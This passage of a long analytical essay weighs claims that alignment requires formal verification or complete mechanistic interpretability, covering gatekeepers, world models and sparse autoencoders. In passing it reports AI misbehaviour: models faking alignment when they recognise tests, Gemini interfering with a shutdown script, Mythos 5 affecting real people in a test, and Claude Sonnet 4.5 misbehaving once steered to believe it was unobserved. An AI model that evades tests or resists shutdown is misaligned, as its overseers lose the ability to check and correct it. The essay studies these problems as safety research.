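6. **Would the same reasoning support a rival ingredient?** Zadeh and Cheeseman started from the same vague words and concluded that AI needed fuzzy logic and probability respectively. Newell and Simon's argument from the lack of competitors would now favour neural networks, so it can't have shown that symbols were necessary.

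A claim can fail these tests and still be true. Someone in 1960 who had tried a thousand settings of a perceptron without getting it to compute exclusive-or might have guessed that the task needed an extra unit. The guess was correct, but the argument would have failed the third test because a thousand settings are a tiny sample of the possibilities. An argument that fails a test gives us little reason to believe its claim, but the failure isn't evidence that the claim is false.

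The first, second and fifth tests check whether the claim is clear enough to be worth arguing over, and its defenders can often fix a failure by being more specific. The third, fourth and sixth check whether the argument supports the claim, and fixing a failure there usually takes new evidence or a new proof.

### Why five disputes give no base rate

The five disputes in the table are too poor a sample to show that the next necessity claim will probably fail. They are famous because able people argued about them for decades, which happens only when a claim is bold and difficult to settle. Once somebody proves a necessity claim, it usually ends up in a textbook and people stop thinking of it as a dispute. For example, almost nobody lists "exclusive-or needs an extra unit" among the great controversies of AI. Claims refuted within a week are mostly forgotten too.

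The five results aren't independent either. Large neural networks, most of them trained on text, supplied nearly all the important counterexamples, so one unexpected development counted against all five claims. Treating this as five separate failures would be a mistake. The score also depends on how we count. The single claim about symbols was split into six versions, each with its own verdict, and a different split could make the record look better or worse.

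Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) illustrates the risk of extrapolating from a few cases. He saw dramatic early success followed by philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties, first in the decades after 1958 and again around 1988. He took the criticisms of deep learning in 2018 as the start of a third round. Two rounds are very weak evidence of a cycle, and the next eight years brought the fastest progress in the history of AI.

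We can still use the record as a collection of bad arguments, to check whether a new argument makes the same mistakes. But we can't use it to estimate the chance that a claim about alignment is false.

### Why claims about alignment are harder to refute

Researchers can refute a claim that a capability requires a particular ingredient by building a system that has the capability without the ingredient. For claims about alignment, a system that seems aligned is a more doubtful counterexample, because it may have learned the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did, or may have detected that it is being tested.

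Suppose someone claims that alignment requires a certain ingredient, and developers build a model without it that behaves well for a year. This is evidence against the claim, but its defender can reasonably refuse to accept the model as a counterexample, because the model may only seem aligned. The same kind of objection would be an evasion in an argument about whether a program can win at chess.

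This makes the fifth test more important, because a good result is easy to explain away afterwards. Defenders and critics need to agree beforehand on what evidence they would accept. For example, researchers could plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a proposed method finds it, since they would know the right answer. A method that reliably found such goals would seriously challenge the claim that only some other method can provide assurance. It would not disprove the claim, because goals that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

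Bad behaviour is easier to recognise, but it doesn't prove that the ingredient is necessary. If a model without the ingredient does something terrible, we know that this model was not aligned, but not that the ingredient would have prevented the behaviour or that nothing else would have. Concluding that the ingredient is necessary would be the same mistake as inferring from a thousand unsuccessful programs without symbols that a successful one must have them.

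Many of the counterexamples in this debate are also only ideas. Armstrong and colleagues discuss the claim that AI systems will probably be dangerous unless people program them exceptionally well. Critics had proposed many easy ways to avoid the danger, and each time the claim's defenders found a flaw. Armstrong and colleagues count this as some evidence for the claim, but not proof. This record is a fair reason to distrust the next easy solution, but it is weaker support for the claim itself, because the defenders were judging proposals that nobody had built and because the argument again relies on the absence of a successful rival.

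The other big difference is the harm that waiting could do. If a company wrongly believed that its products needed fuzzy logic, it could find out from a competitor and lose only some time and money. With alignment, the clear failure that would settle the argument may be what people are trying to prevent. UK AISI learned how far Mythos 5 would go in the July test only after the model had taken actions that affected real people and organisations. A more capable system could do irreversible damage.

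It can therefore make sense to act on a claim that is probably false. Suppose a system has a one in five chance of being unsafe without some ingredient, an unsafe system would cause $100 billion of damage, and the ingredient would prevent this for $1 billion. Leaving it out would cause $20 billion of damage on average, so it is well worth including.

This calculation supports buying the ingredient, but it doesn't show that the ingredient is necessary. The same calculation could justify a rival ingredient, and developers who can't afford both must still work out which one reduces the risk more. The argument also depends on the ingredient being available. If nobody can supply it for ten years, insisting on it means either persuading every developer to wait or letting some go ahead without it. In the second case, spending on the missing ingredient may have taken money from cheaper precautions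 that would have made those systems safer.

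## The claim that alignment requires formal verification

Testing a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs somebody tried, but formal verification can cover every input. To verify a program that sorts lists, an engineer first writes a specification, for example that the output must be in increasing order and contain the same items as the input. Then the engineer, or an AI system, constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible list. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones.

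The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want people to demand proofs like this from powerful AI. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best people at hacking, persuasion and much else. They want infrastructure that stays safe even if an AGI, or a criminal using one, attacks it. They call current alignment training valuable but inadequate, and they want proofs that hold whether or not the AI that wrote them is aligned. Strictly speaking, they claim that people need proofs to control AI because they can't count on its being aligned.

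### Proofs, hardware and contracts

The plan has five parts:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do in training.
2. People write a specification for a new program, and AI helps them notice what they have left out.
3. AI writes the program as ordinary software, along with a proof that it meets the specification. Software that comes with such a proof is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.
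4. Provably compliant hardware checks the proof and won't run the program if the check fails.
5. Provable contracts extend the checks to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a drone or a DNA synthesiser would confirm that an action follows the rules before allowing it. Further contracts would control how people can change the rules, for instance by specifying a vote.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, or understand the proof, because a program can check it. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can take an enormous search, and one proof checker is only about 300 lines of Python.

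Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. They propose a system in which the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety.

They also expect that people will generally deploy ordinary software rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. AI would write this software or extract it from a trained network. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compared this to what we would do if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. We would ask him to write the algorithm as code, then verify the code, rather than put him at the controls. This makes sense for a rocket, because engineers can state exactly where it should go. It is much less clear how it would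 work for translation, because nobody knows how to formally specify a good translation.

### The only path to what?

The paper's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", which would mean that nobody can control an AGI without proofs. The claim in the abstract is weaker. There, provably safe systems are "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", so someone might control an AGI without proofs but couldn't guarantee it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves draw this distinction between safety and assurance.

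The abstract's claim is true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. It becomes interesting if people need a guarantee that strong. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without knowing how often it has bad side effects. But drug companies learn this from clinical trials, which give statistical estimates rather than proof. The comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring formal verification.

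### Does every system without a proof have a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument for "the only path" on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from the incompleteness theorem that Lucas used against AI. The completeness theorem implies that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions, it can be proved from those assumptions. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if there is no proof that a computer system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AGI may well find it.

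This is correct for a computer that the assumptions describe completely, but it concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anybody has one. A vending machine might have a million possible states that nobody has ever examined. If none of them lets anyone take a drink without paying, the machine has no flaw to exploit. A check of all million states would prove this, even if nobody ever carries it out. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could in theory be provably safe without anyone writing down the proofs. They reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. That argument is about assurance, so it supports the abstract but not the subtitle.

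The argument is even weaker for the physical world, because our assumptions never describe it completely. If they don't mention whether a door is locked, we can't prove from them that burglars will be kept out. The theorem then implies only that an unlocked door is consistent with the assumptions, even though the real door may be locked.

As a rule of thumb, though, the premise is reasonable. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites a serious security flaw in Bash, a program built into the Unix operating system, that went undiscovered for 25 years. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI that searches faster than people will find more flaws like these. But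 these examples are evidence only about the software people have written so far, and the premise doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

The plan also relies on an unproved assumption. Provable contracts would use digital signatures to confirm who may do what, and nobody has proved outright that attackers can't forge the signatures in common use. The existing security proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. People believe this mainly because past attempts have failed, and an AI that is better at mathematics might succeed. Tegmark and Omohundro could sensibly specify that the contracts are safe only if those problems are hard, but the guarantee would still depend on that assumption.

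### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

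Suppose an AI controls a valve that lets gas into a tank. In the world model, the pressure rises by 2 to 4 units per minute while the valve is open. The specification is that the pressure must never exceed 100. The pressure is now 80, and the AI proposes to open the valve for six minutes. In the worst case the pressure would reach 80 + 6 × 4 = 104, so the verifier rejects the plan. It would accept a plan for four minutes, because the pressure then couldn't exceed 96.

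The AI that proposes the plans can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to check its output. A verifier used this way is often called a gatekeeper. The world model doesn't have to be exact either, as long as the true rate lies within its range. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls this a sound overapproximation. But a wide range makes the gatekeeper more restrictive. If engineers knew only that the pressure rises by somewhere between 0 and 20 units per minute, the gatekeeper could never approve more than one minute.

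Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The options for the world model range from having none to having one derived rigorously from the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read. The approach accepts some guarantees weaker than a proof that harm is impossible, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

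The paper's claim of necessity weakens as it goes on. The abstract says the paper will argue "for the necessity of this approach". The discussion says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees, and suggests extracting an understandable policy from a neural network and proving things about that policy. The conclusion recommends a portfolio of methods that includes testing.

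### What a proof is worth if the model may be wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, provided that the world model and specification are right. Engineers think there is a 1% chance that one of them is wrong, in which case the proof tells us nothing. The most we can conclude is that the probability of harm is no higher than

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

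or about 1%. A better proof that reduces one in a million to one in a billion leaves the total at about 1%. Halving the chance of a mistake in the model or specification halves the total.

This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If one mistake in ten causes harm, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a simpler backup if the world stops behaving as the model predicts. A monitor that prevented harm in nine out of ten such cases would also reduce the limit tenfold.

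Small errors can also build up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If a proof covers n steps, the system should stay within its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours.

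Tests can also support a 1% limit, since about 300 independent passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million passes in a row. Nobody can run that many realistic tests of a rare disaster, which is the best reason to want proofs. But a proof supports a limit of one in a million only if people are about that sure that the model and the specification are correct. Tests have a similar weakness, because they are poor evidence if the AI behaves differently when it notices that it is being tested.

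### Dickson, Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's 2024 argument that proofs can provide guarantees only about simplified models of the world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also thought that guarantees about the physical world would need unrealistically detailed data about its current state, and would at best cover short periods.

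Omohundro replied in the discussion of Dickson's article that formal models are "the only practical way" to get assurance against AI attacks. He recommended designing systems so that a specified class of adversaries provably can't break specified safety criteria, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. This is a good answer for keys, but it guarantees much less than Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted in 2023, which was software that would produce only biological designs "provably safe for humans". That would require a model of everything a molecule could do to a body. A synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens, one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is far more realistic, but it might still make a new pathogen.

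An adversary can also fall outside the specified class. A computer's circuit diagram may imply that a program can't alter a protected memory cell, but in a "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, causing an electrical disturbance that changes the protected cell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book about the danger of superintelligent AI. They answer no. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current knowledge, but they think a proof that it would be good is probably impossible even in principle.

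*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that Dickson overlooks everything between certainty and a rough estimate. A conservative model can support a firm limit without complete data, as in the tank example, and even a short guarantee is useful if the system must be verified again before it continues. It adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. These points are fair, and they support the article's stated conclusion that the approach is worth serious investment, which is a much weaker claim than that it is "the only path".

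Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, made three objections in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*:

- **Neural networks are too big.** Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove things about the network itself, but less so for a gatekeeper that checks only its output.
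- **A world model relocates the problem.** Someone still has to show that the model matches reality. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and examining each danger directly.
- **Verified tools can't replace capable AI.** He expects explicit software to lose to machine learning at the things machine learning does best. And anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

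The second objection is right about where the difficulty ends up, but moving the difficulty there can still help, because engineers may find it easier to check how fast a tank fills than to check everything a neural network might do with a valve.

### What people have verified

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose kernel with a complete proof that its C code meets its specification.

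In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that their proof of the seL4 kernel ran to about 200,000 lines, or more than 20 for every line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly half of them spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Later proofs covered the compiled program as well. The kernel is deliberately small, so complicated jobs, including much of memory management, happen outside it, where the proof doesn't apply.

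Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs about software can improve security in the physical world, even though nobody proved that the helicopter was safe to fly.

Proofs about neural networks are much more limited. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so it is positive for every such input. If a later unit subtracts this result from an exact copy of it, the answer is always 0, but the ranges alone show only that it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The bounds can get looser with every layer. More careful methods track how the values are related,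 but the extra work soon becomes unmanageable.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with only 300 hidden units. By 2022 an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. One task was to prove that small changes to some pixels wouldn't change the classifier's answer. The largest language models are thousands of times bigger. Besides size, another obstacle is that "the model doesn't deceive its users" isn't a precise statement, as the claim about pixels is.

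### AI can now find many of the proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing code and proving that it met its specification. They hoped AI would soon do both. Two years later, Tegmark reported that language models could write code and a proof from a specification in 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny and the Rust tool fill in much of the proof automatically, whereas Lean leaves more of it to the model.

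He also said that success at the easier job of verifying existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every problem that at least one tested model solved. The best single model solved about 89%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the earlier 68%. Most tasks in both tests involved a single function, so they were far smaller than a kernel.

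Progress since then has been very fast. In August 2025 the best AI system had proved just over half of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a difficult university mathematics contest. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built around Anthropic's Fable 5 proved 669 of the benchmark's 672 problems. It also proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a proof checker accepted every proof. The model had no special training for the task. The system let the model split a problem among copies of itself, using more than 300 for the hardest proofs.

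These results greatly weaken the objection that proofs are too hard to find, but they don't remove it for large programs. Ganguly and colleagues' system settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, an existing test of verified programming, by proving or disproving each statement. But it proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about more realistic programs, with half an hour for each. The collection these came from includes some deliberately false statements, so even a perfect system probably couldn't prove them all. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify whole collections of connected modules. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 collections but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, without building up the shared results that a large proof needs.

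Researchers have also started to test AI on seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that processing a single step of the seL4 proof can take more than a minute, which slows down any search. Still, anyone who argued in 2023 that verification would always need years of expert labour was extrapolating from the tools available then, as Papert did when he warned that neural networks scale badly.

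### Writing the right specification

A better prover doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose the engineer with the sorting program had asked only for the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their collection that allowed similarly trivial solutions, some because their writers had left something out.

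AI can catch some of these mistakes. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the example code violated it, and this exposed several errors that manual review had missed. The method works when a specification contradicts itself or the code, but it doesn't detect one that is consistent and too weak, such as the sorting specification that permits an empty list. To notice that, someone has to compare the specification with what people wanted. A proof can't make this comparison, because it relates only formal statements and nobody has written down what people wanted in a formal language.

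Even simple requirements can be specified badly. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in would meet the specification. "Never give harmful advice" is far harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else happens. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable AI optimises for it. They hope that AI will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. That seems likely to help, but people still have to decide which candidate they meant.

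### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

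In November 2025 the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the job. David Dalrymple, its director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The agency said it believed in the vision as strongly as before.

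The programme's goal changed in May 2026. Ammann, by then its director, wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would instead focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. She also wrote that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme now funds ways for people to write and check them.

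The cancelled competition is evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce, which makes formal verification more practical but no more necessary. The change of goal reflects a judgment about politics and timing, so it isn't evidence that AI can be safe without gatekeepers. It still matters in practice, because if developers won't all adopt gatekeepers before they deploy very capable AI, people need precautions that work without them, whether or not alignment requires formal verification.

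Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections to power grids and water systems. A firewall is a good target for verification because engineers can say precisely which traffic it should block. But it enforces only the rules people give it. In the UK AISI test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 could reach real people and organisations because the testers had left internet access on. A verified firewall set to allow that access would have let the traffic through.

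### Applying the six tests

The two versions of "the only path" do poorly on the tests drawn from earlier necessity claims and proofs.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Are the goal and standard fixed? | No. The subtitle asks for control and the abstract for a guarantee, and neither says how much risk is acceptable |
| Must designers build the ingredient in? | Not into the AI. A gatekeeper can check its output from outside, but people have to supply the specification and a trusted checker |
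| Does the argument exclude alternatives nobody has tried? | No. It points out the weaknesses of testing and current alignment training |
| Do the proof's premises hold of real systems? | Only for a computer that the assumptions describe completely |
| Did the defenders say what would refute the claim? | No. Tegmark and Omohundro ask rivals to explain how they guarantee success, but don't say what they would accept other than a proof |
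| Would the same reasoning support a rival ingredient? | Yes. An adversary might also exploit any part of a system that nobody understands, which would make complete understanding necessary too |

The last result is particularly awkward because the reasoning also counts against formal verification. If people can't trust anything without a proof, they can't trust a specification either, since nobody can prove that it captures what they want.

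The subtitle's claim is still open. Nobody has built the kind of AGI it describes and shown that it is under control, with or without proofs. The abstract's claim is too vague to score because it leaves unclear whether strong evidence short of a proof could count as a guarantee.

A weaker version of the claim is true. When engineers can state exactly what software must do and attackers can choose its inputs, a proof can give more assurance than any practical number of tests. The programs that confine an AI agent, check its permissions and protect its weights from theft often fit this description, and AI is making them much easier to verify.

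## The claim that alignment requires complete mechanistic interpretability

Nobody can yet specify honesty precisely enough for a proof checker, so some researchers hope to find out whether a model is honest by looking inside it. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there" (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but has since become one of the best-informed critics of that view.

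### The argument from faking

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave exactly as an aligned model would.
2. So good behaviour doesn't show testers which kind of model they have.
3. To deceive people, a model has to work out somewhere in its network what to hide and what to show instead. Faking those computations is much harder than faking an answer.
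4. So researchers who can read the computations can tell the two kinds of model apart.
5. No other method can do this.
6. If researchers can read only part of the network, the deception may be in the rest.
7. So nobody can be justifiably confident that a model is aligned without understanding it completely.

Steps 1 to 4 support the claim that interpretability is useful, step 5 adds that it is necessary, and step 6 adds that it must be complete. The conclusion is about assurance that a model is aligned, since reading a model's internals doesn't make it aligned.

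Step 2 holds for a model that fakes perfectly, but a model that recognises only some tests will sometimes reveal that it is faking. Testers can also make faking harder with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025 Nanda suggested asking many copies of a model the same question when the copies can't coordinate their answers. He also suggested editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have already concluded that it isn't being tested.

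Step 3 is plausible, but it depends on how developers use what they find. Suppose they build a detector for deceptive computations and train the model until the detector flags nothing. The training may have made the model honest, or it may have pushed the same computations into a form that the detector misses. The second outcome doesn't require the model to know that the detector exists, because training favours any change that reduces detections.

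### Who makes which claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He compared looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. But he wrote that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to detect *most* problems reliably. The company is similarly cautious on its website, calling the safety of neural networks hard to reason about without understanding what happens inside them.

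A month later Nanda published an essay rebutting the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He first attributed the claim to Amodei, then corrected the essay because, on a closer reading, Amodei had not gone that far. He also stressed that he was criticising a position he used to hold.

It is hard to find a prominent researcher who now defends the strongest version, that assurance requires complete understanding. But step 6 is a natural worry. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Robert Wiblin suggested to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%.

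### Features, superposition and circuits

Understanding a network completely would involve finding its features, which are things inside it that stand for concepts. In early image networks, researchers found single neurons that responded to wheels or to cars, and could see that the car neuron detected wheels underneath. But many neurons responded to things that seemed unrelated, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

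The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network could use these activations (the numbers that the neurons produce):

- Cat: (1, 0)
- Car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Dog: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three concepts, with cat as (1, 0), car as (−0.5, 0.87) and dog as (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are evenly spaced around a circle. To check for a cat, a later unit multiplies the two activations by 1 and 0 and adds the results. It gets 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a dog, so a negative total can be treated as "no cat". If a picture contains both a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check for each gives only about 0.5. The network can still work if most concepts are absent most of the time, but anyone who studied either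 neuron by itself would have trouble saying what it was for.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover the original directions. It has a long list of candidate features and describes each set of activations as a mixture of a few of them. If x is the activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, a typical training procedure minimises

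‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where no fᵢ can be negative. The first part is the error in the description. The second discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People or AI systems then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Anthropic found features as specific as genres of music that express discontent. When its researchers artificially strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

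A circuit is a group of features that work together. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

By 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case those 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. He also expected millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced only a few.

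### What would count as complete?

In one sense researchers already have complete information about a model, because they can record every weight and activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain. Nanda pointed this out to Wiblin and added that nobody knows what the numbers mean. Complete interpretability therefore has to mean a complete explanation, and it isn't obvious how anyone would recognise one.

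Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, admits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field has no fully rigorous definition of full understanding, but he thinks progress towards it can be measured. Researchers can write down an explanation of when each feature should be active, then run the model with the activations these explanations predict in place of the real ones. If the model works as well as before, the explanations have captured what matters for its performance. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind that Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker ones.

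Even a perfect-looking score would not answer step 6. If a deceptive mechanism affects one conversation in a million, an explanation that omits it will still predict the model's average performance almost perfectly.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal made sense. The commenter argued that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. They could look up only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. The commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious if people settled for a good argument without certainty.

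### Nanda's reasons for doubt

In a 2025 essay, Nanda gave several reasons to think that interpretability would not become highly reliable, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

A sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, never reproduces a model's activations exactly, and what it leaves out may matter. Researchers can also misread the features they find with it.

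Nobody has a true account of a large model to compare an explanation with, and a wrong explanation can pass several tests. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have replaced the stored fact. But later work found that if someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a much stronger signal that overrode the old fact without replacing it.

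Models seem to contain some tidy mechanisms and a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guessed that an important ability such as deception would be one of the tidy mechanisms, but he couldn't be sure.

A researcher who finds a mechanism for deception in a model has learned something important, but it is hard to prove that a model has no such mechanism. A search that finds nothing may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model, or even 99.99%, would be enough to rule one out.

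These reasons count against steps 4 and 7 in different ways. They suggest that reading a model's internals won't reliably separate honest models from deceptive ones, which undermines step 4, but they don't show that some other method will. Nanda rejects the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path mainly because he doesn't think interpretability is reliable. He is pessimistic that any method will provide reliable safeguards against superintelligence, so complete understanding could still be necessary for confidence in such safeguards and also be out of reach. Developers would then have to hold off building a superintelligent system or build it without that confidence.

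He was less certain about the distant future. He wrote that he couldn't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability might achieve.

### DeepMind changes direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, test its work on measurable versions of them, and start with the simplest method that might work.

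One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. At first it mostly tried to reduce their reconstruction error, but it later felt it had learned little from this. Then it tried them on practical tasks. One was to build a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect whether some concept is present. The researchers expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, but this mostly turned out to be false. According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are quite good for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

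Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. In one case, Google's Gemini model interfered with a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the interference stopped completely. Nanda had thought the behaviour might be a real warning sign, but this black-box method changed his mind.

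### The steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence for looking inside models comes from a test Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. But it had become much better at recognising tests, so it could have been behaving well only because it recognised these ones.

Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction that roughly represented being tested. They then reran the alignment tests while subtracting this direction from the model's activations, which made the model less inclined to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

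The 8% is an estimate of how often the model would behave this way when it thought nobody was testing it. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because changing a network's activations can affect its behaviour for unrelated reasons. Either way, the earlier 0% result was falsely reassuring, and access to the model's internals revealed the problem.

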